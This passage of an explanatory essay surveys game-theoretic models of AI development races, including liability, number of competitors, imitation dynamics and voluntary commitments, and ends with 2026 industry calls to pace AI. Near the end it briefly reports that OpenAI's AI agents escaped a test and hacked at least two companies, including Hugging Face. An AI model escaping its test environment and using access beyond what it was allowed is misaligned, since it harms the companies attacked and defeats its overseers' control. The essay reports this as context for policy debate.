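Suppose the rival would deploy later, after more safety work, so that r is 0.9. A player would then prefer to let its rival go first if H were above 700. Tan assumes that safety improves with time because developers use the time for research. If safety researchers can learn little without more capable systems to study, as some advocates of racing argue, waiting would improve safety less, r would be closer to p, and Tan's result would be closer to correct.

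A player may also think its rival is less careful. If r is 0.7 and H is 500, the advantage of being first is 120 instead of 70. Tan calls the extra 50 a "saviour premium". This premium grows with H, so the developer that fears a disaster most may be in the greatest hurry. Tan reads public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as examples of this reasoning. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, although at least one must be wrong.

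### How much liability would make waiting worthwhile?

Since the shared harm cancels, Tan proposes a private liability that only the player that deploys pays. If that player pays Y when its system is unsafe, going first is better for it than letting the other go first by pV − I − (1 − p)Y. With the original numbers, this is 70 − 0.2Y, so any liability above 350 makes each player prefer to let the other go first.

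A general rule has to work for any value of V. If Y equals H, no player would want to be first until deployment was profitable for itself, but that leaves out the harm to the other player. Counting the harm to both raises the required liability to 2H, which is Tan's threshold. In the example, Y would be 1,000, and deployment would have to wait until V reached 262.5, where the two players together would break even.

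No developer could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and the worst catastrophes would leave nobody alive to collect the money. Tan therefore suggests that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. He thinks the threshold of twice the cost is most useful as a target for accidents that society would survive, and that smaller sums would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

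The posted sum could be much smaller than Tan's formula implies. The formula assumes that a developer pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe, which happens a fifth of the time in the example. If the developer were certain to lose the money for deploying without a certificate, 200 would have the same effect as a liability of 1,000. But the players in Tan's model are sovereign states, and no regulator has the authority to make both the United States and China post the money.

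## Does having more developers make the race more dangerous?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, even though each brings its own talent and money. Competition may also make AI cheaper, and economists usually favour competition because it lowers prices. In Cournot's mineral springs example, a single seller charges 6 and three sellers charge 3.

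*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a fixed pool of resources. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. In the model, when more firms divide the pool, the industry as a whole puts more of it into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

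### Why more rivals mean more speed

An example with simpler equations than theirs gives the same result. Suppose there are n equal firms, and a firm's chance of being first is its share of the industry's total speed. If the winner spent a share a of its resources on speed, its AGI causes a disaster with probability a. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a disaster costs every firm 1. A firm that spends a on speed while each rival spends b can expect

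[a(1 − 2a) − (n − 1)b²] / [a + (n − 1)b].

In equilibrium, no firm can raise this amount by changing a, and all firms choose the same share, (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff | Payoff for a firm that quits while the rest carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

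Firms give up more safety for speed in a crowded race because each has more wins to take from its rivals. Suppose a firm can become a tenth faster by giving up a fixed amount of safety, however many rivals it has. If it is one of two firms, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent, an improvement of about 5 per cent. If it is one of ten, its chance rises from 10 to 10.9 per cent, an improvement of about 9 per cent.

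In this example, danger depends on the share of its budget that the winner spent on safety, so a small firm is no more dangerous than a large one that spends the same share. If danger depended on the amount spent instead, splitting the same pool of money among more firms would probably do more harm, because each firm would have less to spend on its own tests.

### Racing at an expected loss

With four firms in the example, each expects −0.09, although all would get 0 if nobody built AGI. None quits, because a firm that left the other three to race would expect −0.27. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find a critical market size above which firms expect to lose from AGI rather than gain, but still race. In an article by her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and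 hope to win.

The critical number of firms in the example is 2 + 1/D, where D is the harm from a disaster divided by the value of a safe win. The number is three when the harm equals the value and six when the harm is a quarter of the value, so it rises as the disaster gets milder. It never falls below two, because two firms that face a terrible disaster respond by spending more on safety. In Tan's model, by contrast, two players can expect a loss because the danger of their systems is fixed.

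According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the chance of disaster when there are fewer firms than the critical market size and raises it when there are more. The example shows the same reversal once waiting has a cost. Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent a year, and a firm that spent everything on speed would reach AGI at a rate of 0.1 a year. Giving every firm ten times the resources then lowers the chance of disaster from 24 to 21 per cent with two firms, leaves it at 25 per cent with three, and raises it from 29 to 31 per cent with ten.

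A firm that speeds up gives up whatever it could expect from letting the race continue. If AGI is worth having on balance, extra resources bring that benefit closer, so each firm has more to lose from a reckless win. If AGI is a net loss, extra resources bring the loss closer, and winning becomes more attractive because it is the only consolation. A limit on chips could therefore make an industry of two firms more dangerous and an industry of ten safer. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. She and her colleagues also think a cautious public project could help in some circumstances, so an extra developer does not necessarily add to the danger.

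### How much of the danger comes from the prize?

Gan asks how much more slowly the same developers would move under a common rule. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs divide their computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research, which always gets 5 per cent of the total. A lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but the losers keep something of value unless there is a catastrophe.

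Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up, with a year of safety research cutting the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. But delay also leaves people exposed for longer to the systems already in use. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The case for a common rule therefore depends on the disputed claim that researchers can learn enough about safety during the delay.

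Gan calculates how far one more month of delay must reduce the total of the monthly risks before a lab accepts it. With N labs, this hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly interest rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. Gan sets r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, which gives three labs a hurdle of 8.25 per cent. Interest accounts for 0.25 of this, the danger to other labs that each lab ignores for 0.5, and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule the hurdle is only 0.25 per cent, because all the labs finish together and nobody loses ground by waiting.

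| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Finishing early does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, closing 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts a third of the danger behaves as if every gain from speed, including better odds of the prize, were three times as large as it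 is. On average across the two orders, the contest explains 65 per cent of the gap.

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from estimates. He also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. His model therefore cannot show that real labs would race this fast. If the danger at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 per cent. If the danger is below about 12 per cent, interest and the ignored danger would push labs past the assumed speed even without a contest.

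The common rule is also more extreme than one might guess from the 69 months the labs take to finish, because it almost stops capability research. The labs still finish because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months regardless of what they do, so it grows nearly 3,000-fold over that time. A rule that could delay the finish by at most a year would leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

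Gan also finds that labs race harder when there are more of them, although each new lab in his model brings its own computing power. The chance of catastrophe in the model is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. These figures assume that an extra lab affects the risk only by changing incentives. If each lab also adds its own danger, labs may do less research in response, but the total danger still rises with every lab from the first to the fifth.

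### What can one firm's restraint achieve?

If only one of Gan's three labs adopted the common rule's pace, the other two would cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a drop 27 per cent as large as when the rule binds all three labs.

In UChicago Harris's more hopeful account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to more safety, and every firm can end up better off. In the two-firm example, if one firm commits to spending 10 per cent on speed instead of 20, the other's best reply is about 15.5 per cent, and the chance of disaster falls from 20 to 13 per cent. The committed firm's payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.22 and its rival's rises to 0.38, so each firm would rather the other made the commitment.

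The rival also slows only partway in this example, so the two models disagree less than they seem to. Much of the remaining difference may come from what the losers keep. In Gan's model, a small cut by one lab makes the others slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times that amount. Gan's baseline sets it at exactly three times, so the other labs respond only to a large cut.

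When one lab holds back, its rivals become more likely to win. If losers get nothing, this makes the rivals less eager to take further risks, because they already expect more of the prize. If losers keep a lot, the rivals care more about how much another month's lead would improve their odds. A lead improves the odds most in an even contest between two labs, which is roughly what remains when one of three falls back, so the other two may speed up.

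More developers make it less likely that one firm's restraint will spread. Under Gan's condition, restraint would spread among four labs only if the prize were more than 8 times what each lab keeps, and among five only if it were more than 15 times. A developer that can earn good money in third place has little reason to copy a cautious rival.

Both models have firms choose their speed once. Fudenberg and Koh instead model firms that can see each other stop, and show that the argument for stopping works with any number of firms. Once the risk is high enough, the last firm still running would stop by itself. The firm before it can therefore stop knowing that the last will follow, and the same reasoning extends to all the others. Adding developers does less harm if each can still see what the rest are doing.

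### Would it help to publish everything?

Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published every capability finding immediately. They would all work from the same knowledge, so no lab could get ahead by doing more research. Each lab would also take full account of the danger. With three labs, one lab's research would contribute a third of the shared progress and a third of the shared danger, so that lab would weigh the two in the same proportion as the whole industry does.

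The result requires complete and immediate publication. A lab that published six months late would have a six-month head start, which in Gan's model multiplies its odds of beating a rival by almost 1.6. Each lab would therefore be tempted to hold back its best findings, and publication alone would not prevent this. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings. Gan defines catastrophe as losing control of AI, so his result leaves out the danger that published findings would help someone build a weapon.

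Publishing safety findings can make every lab's system safer without showing rivals how to build a more capable one, but it does not end the race.

### The case for keeping competitors

A single lab in Gan's model would choose the same pace as three labs under the common rule, because it would bear all the danger and have nobody to beat. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include consolidation among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments. But a single developer could charge customers more, and it might gain power that nobody else could check.

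Gan's numbers can be used to calculate how bad that concentration of power would have to be to justify a race. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 94 per cent with one lab and 25 per cent with three racing labs. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, the race is better only if a safe world with one dominant developer is worth less than about a quarter as much as a safe world with several. With the lower danger of 25 per cent at full speed, that threshold rises to about four fifths. People who disagree about mergers may therefore disagree about the danger of AI, the danger of monopoly, or both.

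A common rule would leave all three labs in business, but they could shape it to benefit themselves. Dario Amodei's September 2026 plan for pacing AI development includes an antitrust exemption so that labs can agree on limits. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* considers the plan in light of the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

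Bueno de Mesquita offers another explanation for why firms ask for rules: common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Both explanations predict that leading developers will call for regulation, so we cannot tell from the calls alone which is right. The content of the rules is better evidence, because a limit on the leaders' own speed restricts them, while an expensive licence mainly burdens newcomers. However, even an equal speed limit would preserve the leader's place. Gan also does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

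The danger of concentrated power also depends on whether a lead lasts. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), models two competing economies, one of which is ahead in AI. Better AI spreads more widely through the leader's economy, and experience using it helps improve it further. The extra income also pays for more hardware. Imitation and delays in building up capital limit the lead.

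Suppose the leader is 10 per cent ahead, and each year reinvestment adds 20 per cent to the gap while imitation removes 30 per cent of it. After ten years the lead is down to about 3.5 per cent. If the two rates were reversed, it would grow to about 26 per cent. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found that the lead shrank in some and grew in others, so lasting dominance is possible but not inevitable. Reinvestment can be enough to produce it, even without AI that rapidly improves itself. The follower can do more to prevent it by acting while the gap is small.

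A lasting lead would also make the prize larger, so labs would race harder. In Gan's model, labs would put 8 per cent of their computing power into capability research if the prize were a quarter of what the industry stood to gain, and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, if it were three quarters. Helping followers to catch up could therefore slow the race and limit the winner's power. It would also give more developers access to dangerous capabilities, a risk that Sytsma's model cannot measure because it leaves out misuse and loss of control.

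## What happens when players copy success instead of calculating, in biology and in AI development?

In 1973 the biologist John Maynard Smith and the population geneticist George Price asked why animals competing for territory, food or mates so often just threaten and push each other until one leaves, when either could seriously harm the other. Maynard Smith thought a single animal that fought without restraint would beat all the others and leave more offspring, so he rejected the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's explanation that animals show restraint because it is good for the species.

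Maynard Smith and Price used game theory but dropped the assumption that players reason. In evolutionary game theory, an animal inherits its strategy, and its payoff is the number of offspring it can expect. Strategies with above-average payoffs become more common, which changes the payoff of every other strategy.

### Hawks and doves

Maynard Smith's best-known game is hawk-dove, the biologists' version of chicken. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injury lowers its payoff by C. A dove threatens but retreats if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, and two doves share the prize.

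| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

If hawks make up a share h of the population, a hawk earns (V − hC)/2 more than a dove on average. Hawks therefore spread when h is below V/C and decline when it is above, so if C is greater than V, their share settles at V/C. With V = 4 and C = 10, 40 per cent of the population are hawks and each animal averages 1.2. A population of doves would average 2, but it could not last, because the first hawk would get 4 from every contest. As hawks spread, they meet each other more often and their average payoff falls, which keeps their numbers down even if no animal acts for the good of the species.

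Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread once nearly everyone uses it. Let E(I, J) be the payoff from using strategy I against strategy J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I), or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

A rare newcomer meets the common strategy almost every time, so it fails if it does worse in those meetings than the common strategy does. If they do equally well, the newcomer fails only if it does worse against other newcomers than the common strategy does. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is also a Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, racing and pacing are both evolutionarily stable, so the result depends on where the population starts. In hawk-dove with the numbers above, neither hawk nor dove is stable, but fighting 40 per cent of the time is.

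The replicator equation describes how fast a strategy spreads:

dx/dt = x(f − F).

Here x is the share of the population that uses the strategy, and dx/dt is how fast that share changes. f is the strategy's average payoff, and F is the average payoff across the whole population. The equation multiplies f − F by x because only animals that already have the strategy can pass it on. When hawks are 10 per cent of the population in the example, their payoff is 1.5 higher than the doves' and 1.35 higher than the average, so their share grows at a rate of 0.1 × 1.35, or 0.135. If nobody uses a strategy, x is zero and the strategy can never appear, so many models add occasional random changes, which biologists call mutations.

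Animals can also avoid fights by following a rule about ownership. Suppose each animal plays hawk when it owns the territory and dove when it intrudes. With the same numbers, and if each animal is the owner half the time, followers of the rule average 2 against each other. A hawk among them would average 0.5 and a dove 1, so the rule is evolutionarily stable. It works like one of Schelling's focal points, though the animals don't have to understand it.

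The zoologist Nicholas Davies tested this idea on speckled wood butterflies in a study published in 1978. Males compete for patches of sunlight on the woodland floor, and about 60 per cent of them held one at any time. The owner always drove off an intruder, even if the owner had settled only a few seconds earlier. When Davies got two males to settle on the same patch without noticing each other, their contest lasted about ten times as long as usual. The ownership rule predicts this, but later researchers suggested instead that owners win because they have been sitting in the sun and a warmer butterfly flies better.

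In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton applied the same reasoning to tit-for-tat. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments (5, 3, 1 and 0) and a 90 per cent chance after each encounter that the two players will meet again, two tit-for-tat players can expect 30 points each. A player that always defects gets only 14 against tit-for-tat, so it cannot spread among them. But a population of defectors is also stable, because they get 10 from each other and a lone tit-for-tat player gets 9 from them. Tit-for-tat can still spread if its users meet each other in slightly more than one encounter in 21, for instance because relatives live close together. The argument applies even to organisms without intelligence, as long as they can respond to what the other player did. However, biologists have found few clear cases of tit-for-tat among unrelated animals.

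### What carries over to companies

Companies don't inherit their strategies, but they do copy each other. If one developer gains customers by releasing a system after a few weeks of testing, others may shorten their own tests. Evolutionary models of AI development therefore replace reproduction with imitation. From time to time, a player compares its payoff with that of another player and copies the other's strategy with probability

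1/(1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly success affects the choice. If β is 0.1, a player copies one that earns 10 more 73 per cent of the time and one that earns 30 more 95 per cent of the time. If β is zero, it tosses a coin. Nobody in these models has to work out an equilibrium, which is an advantage when managers are busy and know little about their rivals' plans.

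Imitation has drawbacks as a model of a small industry. Suppose there are only two players, one hawk and one dove. The hawk wins the prize, V, and the dove gets nothing, so the dove becomes a hawk, even though both will then lose more by fighting than the prize is worth. Each now sees only another hawk, so neither has a better strategy to copy. In a large population, some doves would still earn something from meeting each other, and hawks could copy them. Most of these models of AI development have 100 players or more, whereas the most capable AI systems come from a handful of developers.

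Developers can also look ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm stops because it expects its rival to notice and stop too. An imitator would not stop for that reason, since it copies only what has already succeeded.

Models of AI development may understate how strongly imitation favours unsafe work, because they give each strategy its average payoff, including the chance of ruin. A real company can copy only what it has seen, and until the first disaster, careless developers will seem to do as well as if there were no danger. Animals can evolve caution because many die and others survive to breed, but an industry cannot learn this way from a catastrophe that ends the game for everyone.

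### A race between safe and unsafe developers

Most of this work builds on the race model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). A safe player pays a cost c each round and moves one step, finishing in W rounds. An unsafe player pays nothing and moves s steps each round (s > 1), so it finishes in W/s rounds. Each round, the two players split a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they share if they finish together.

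Unsafe work carries two risks. In any round, others may find out and stop buying the unsafe player's product, so that player earns nothing that round. A player that is unsafe in every round also has a probability p of losing everything it has earned, which falls to p/2 if it is unsafe half the time.

Some players are always safe and some always unsafe. Conditionally safe players use tit-for-tat, so they start safe and then copy their rival.

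Most of the examples use c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. If the race takes 100 rounds and nobody finds out about unsafe work, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| Risk of ruin | Both safe | Unsafe alone | Safe alone | Both unsafe | Game | What prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 121.9 | 0.6 | 61.6 | Deadlock | Unsafe work |
| 60% | 51 | 61.0 | 0.6 | 30.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe work |
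| 70% | 51 | 45.7 | 0.6 | 23.1 | Stag hunt | Unsafe work |
| 80% | 51 | 30.5 | 0.6 | 15.4 | Stag hunt | Safe work |

When the prize is much larger than the income from the market, players earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe, provided p is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe work relative to safe work. But safe work prevails only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent.

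Han and colleagues call the region below 33 per cent the innovation zone. Unsafe work prevails there and earns the players more, so a regulator that enforced safety would lower their payoffs. Between 33 and 78 per cent is the dilemma zone, where unsafe work spreads even though the players would all earn more if everyone worked safely. Above 78 per cent safe work prevails, so Han and colleagues see no need for a regulator to compel it. If unsafe work were three times as fast as safe work, the boundaries would be 67 and 89 per cent.

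Conditionally safe players do not change these boundaries. Against an unsafe rival, such a player falls half a step behind in the first round and then becomes unsafe too. Both then move at the same speed, so it never catches up, and the rival takes the whole prize. Retaliation achieves little when almost all the payoff goes to the winner at the end.

More competitors widen the dilemma zone. With five teams, the lower boundary stays at 33 per cent but the upper one rises from 78 to 94 per cent. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and that team wins. Competition also usually makes a race more dangerous in models where developers calculate, so this result does not depend on whether players calculate or copy.

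"Prevails" describes where the population spends most of its time in the very long run. When the risk of ruin is 80 per cent, the game is a stag hunt, and a population in which everyone is unsafe can persist for a long time. Being safe becomes the better strategy only once about 42 per cent of the players are safe. With 100 players and a β of 0.1, a single safe player has less than one chance in a trillion of converting an unsafe population by being copied. Safety prevails only because a single unsafe player is even less likely to convert a safe population. An industry that starts out unsafe might therefore need a regulator even where the model appears to make one unnecessary.

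A version of the race from July 2026 adds a fourth type of player, which starts unsafe and then copies its rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* introduced this type, which earlier models often left out, to explain how people played a similar game. When imitation is strong, always-unsafe players dominate if the maximum risk of ruin is 10 per cent, the new type dominates at 60 per cent, and conditionally safe players dominate at 90 per cent. Two players of the new type never work safely with each other, because both start unsafe and then copy each other. *Falling Behind* therefore implies that reciprocity can keep a race dangerous as well as make it safe, depending on who moves first and how.

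### When would regulation do harm?

The claim that regulation can do harm depends on the value of speed in the model. Two unsafe players share the same prize as two safe ones, but win it in two thirds of the time. Han and colleagues compare average payoffs per round, so finishing 1.5 times as fast makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much. This makes sense if the winners can start another race immediately, as they might with a series of commercial products.

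The assumption that working 50 per cent faster makes the prize worth 50 per cent more makes less sense for AGI, which can be invented only once. Suppose safe work would take ten years and unsafe work six years and eight months. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, the earlier date would make a single prize worth only about 18 per cent more. The innovation zone would then end at a risk of 15 per cent instead of 33 per cent.

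Social welfare in the model is also just the players' average payoff. Han and colleagues find that the boundaries for a short race stay the same if a disaster harms the safe player too. But nobody outside the race can lose anything in the model. If outsiders also lost nine times the value of the prize in a disaster, unsafe work would be better for players and outsiders combined only when the risk was below about 3 per cent. Counting customers' gains from getting the technology sooner would raise that figure again.

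In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the final prize, and players can be too safe. Suppose buyers have a 50 per cent chance of detecting an unsafe player in each round, and the risk of ruin is 20 per cent. A player then averages 1 if both are safe, 1.8 if it alone is safe, 0.96 if it alone is unsafe and 1.2 if both are unsafe. Safety is the dominant strategy because a safe player gets the whole market whenever buyers catch its rival being unsafe, but both players would earn more if neither were safe. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in such cases. Again, this follows only if the danger falls on the players.

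They find a second reason for too much safety in long races. Without detection, conditionally safe players drive out unsafe ones at any risk above 25 per cent, although players would earn more if everyone were unsafe at risks below 50 per cent. This result depends heavily on the basic formula, which gives no risk of ruin to a conditionally safe player that meets an unsafe one, even though that player is itself unsafe in every round but the first. If it ran the same risk as its rival, both thresholds would be 50 per cent, and conditional players would no longer cause too much safety.

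### Players with unequal influence

In the basic model, any player may meet and copy any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead placed the players on networks, where each raced against and copied only its neighbours. The results hardly changed on a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours, but they changed a good deal on scale-free networks, where most players have few links and a few, called hubs, have very many. On these networks, unsafe work became less common over much of the dilemma zone, though it did not disappear.

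This happens because a player's score is the sum of its payoffs from all its races. A hub scores highly because it takes part in many races, so its neighbours copy it. At a risk of 60 per cent, an unsafe hub whose neighbours have all copied it gets 30.8 from each race, while a safe hub in the same position gets 51. Safe hubs therefore outscore unsafe ones over time. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's score by its number of links, the effect disappeared. The result therefore holds only if competing in many markets brings more success than competing in a few, and if others notice the total.

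They then made some players always work safely, beginning with the best connected. In short races, a small minority of such players greatly reduced unsafe work in the dilemma zone and discouraged it less in the innovation zone. In very long races with a thousand players, making only the largest hub always work safely usually led everyone else to do the same, even where they would have earned more from unsafe work.

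Supervising only the few most influential companies could be a good way to regulate the thousands of firms that build products on other companies' AI systems. It would help less with the leading developers, because there are only a few and they all compete with each other. Their situation is closer to the basic model, in which every player meets every other and there are no hubs to influence the rest.

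### Letting developers choose to be bound

A regulator that wants to punish unsafe work only in the dilemma zone has to know how risky a technology is, which may be impossible until it is in wide use. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) studies rewards and punishments in the same race. Punishing all unsafe work can reduce it in the dilemma zone, but can also suppress it when the risk is low and unsafe work gives the players the highest payoff.

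Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, proposed letting developers choose whether to commit to safety. Before a race, two players can agree to work safely, but the agreement holds only if both sign it. A player that signs and then works unsafely is penalized, while one that refuses to sign can work unsafely without penalty.

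The players who make agreements work sign if the other signs, keep their word and punish cheats. If the other refuses, they work unsafely too, so refusing gives no advantage over them. In the short-race example, two signatories get 51 each, and any pair without an agreement gets 77(1 − p) each. Signing is better when the risk p is above about 34 per cent, which is almost exactly where the dilemma zone begins. Below that, players who refuse to sign do better and spread. No regulator has to estimate the risk, because the success of each group shows whether it is above or below that boundary. When the risk is high, players who are safe without any agreement take over.

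Signatories still have to deal with cheats. In the model, punishment slows the cheat and may also slow the punisher. Suppose it takes 1 off a cheat's speed of 1.5 and 0.3 off the punisher's speed of 1. The cheat then moves at 0.5 and the punisher at 0.7, so the cheat loses the race. If punishment also took a full 1 off the punisher's speed, the punisher would stop moving and the cheat would win. Han and colleagues find that some cheats survive when punishing slows the punisher this much. Players who sign and keep their word but leave the punishing to others weaken the threat of punishment while avoiding the loss of speed.

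An outside institution can punish cheats instead, with similar results. A lighter penalty leaves more unsafe work in the dilemma zone. Both versions assume that the punisher can tell when a signatory has broken its commitment.

The freedom to refuse protects innovation in this model, but it is also the model's main weakness for AI. If a disaster harmed people outside the race, two developers could both do well by refusing to sign, and the scheme would not make them account for the danger to others. Pairs are also easier to bind than groups. A developer with four rivals is building one system, so it can't be safe towards the three that sign and unsafe towards the one that doesn't.

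### Who makes the regulator do its job?

In the models so far, regulation is a penalty that follows every violation. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) makes regulators players too. Regulators, which might be public agencies or private auditing firms, can save money by not enforcing the rules. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, and developers decide whether to make it safe. Successful strategies spread within each group.

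In the basic version, a regulator is funded whenever users adopt AI, whether or not it has enforced anything. Enforcement only adds costs, so regulators that neglect it always do better, and others copy them. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety, and a larger fine doesn't change this because no regulator imposes it.

One remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. Suppose everyone uses AI, enforcement costs a regulator 1, and catching a violator earns it 4 after the cost of punishment. Enforcement is then worthwhile only while more than a quarter of developers are unsafe. As more developers become safe, regulators find fewer violators and begin to neglect enforcement again. This is why Alalawi and colleagues find that rewards produce some safe development but not a fully safe industry.

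The other remedy is for users to trust AI only when its regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that neglects enforcement then loses its funding, because nobody adopts the systems it oversees. The regulator can benefit from enforcing the rules even when every developer is safe, as long as the funding exceeds the cost of enforcement.

Users can respond this way only if they know how good each regulator is. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) notes that the 2024 model did not specify how users would learn this, and adds journalists and other commentators who can investigate developers or regulators. In another extension, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), language models play the users, developers and regulators. Conditional trust sometimes made cooperation worse, and the result depended on which language model was used.

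The earlier models treat trust as a single decision to adopt a system. In *Trust or Check?*, by Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), users deal with a developer repeatedly, and trusting it means checking its conduct less often. Some users adopt without ever checking. Others check in every round and stop using a system that proves unsafe. A third type checks until it has seen several safe rounds in a row and then checks only occasionally.

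In one example, a developer earns 4 in each round in which a user adopts its system. Making the system safe costs 0.5 a round, while the penalty for an unsafe system is only 0.1. Against users who never check, an unsafe developer therefore earns 3.9 a round and a safe one 3.5. A user who checks leaves an unsafe developer after the first of ten rounds, which cuts that developer's average to 0.39 a round. A safe developer therefore earns more than an unsafe one if more than about 11 per cent of adopters check.

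Checking developers costs users money and gains them nothing when every developer is safe. Users who don't check then do better, and others copy them until too few users check to deter unsafe development. In the simulations of Bashir and colleagues, developers became fully safe when checking was cheap. When a check cost an eighth of what a user gained from safe AI, the industry cycled through safety, complacency and unsafe work. When it cost a quarter, developers became unsafe and users abandoned AI.

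If the penalty for unsafe AI is larger than the cost of making AI safe, users don't need to check whether it is safe. Safe and widely used AI is then stable even if everybody trusts blindly. But if unsafe AI harms its users, an industry that nobody trusts is also stable, however large the penalty, because users gain nothing by adopting an unsafe system and developers gain nothing by making a safe one that nobody will buy.

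This version again assumes that the penalty is automatic, although in the 2024 model regulators may have no reason to impose it. It also assumes that a user who checks can tell whether a system is safe, but Askell and colleagues think buyers can't easily judge this.

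## Can competing developers slow down together without a government?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they named competition as the obstacle. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has a way to slow them all at once.

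A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive made a more detailed proposal on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the attack on Hugging Face. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors, so that progress keeps getting faster. He proposed three steps:

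1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei said a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the systems of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

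Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay too. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta also trains large models, was not among those who endorsed it. Altman's promise to admit evaluators did not commit OpenAI to slowing down.

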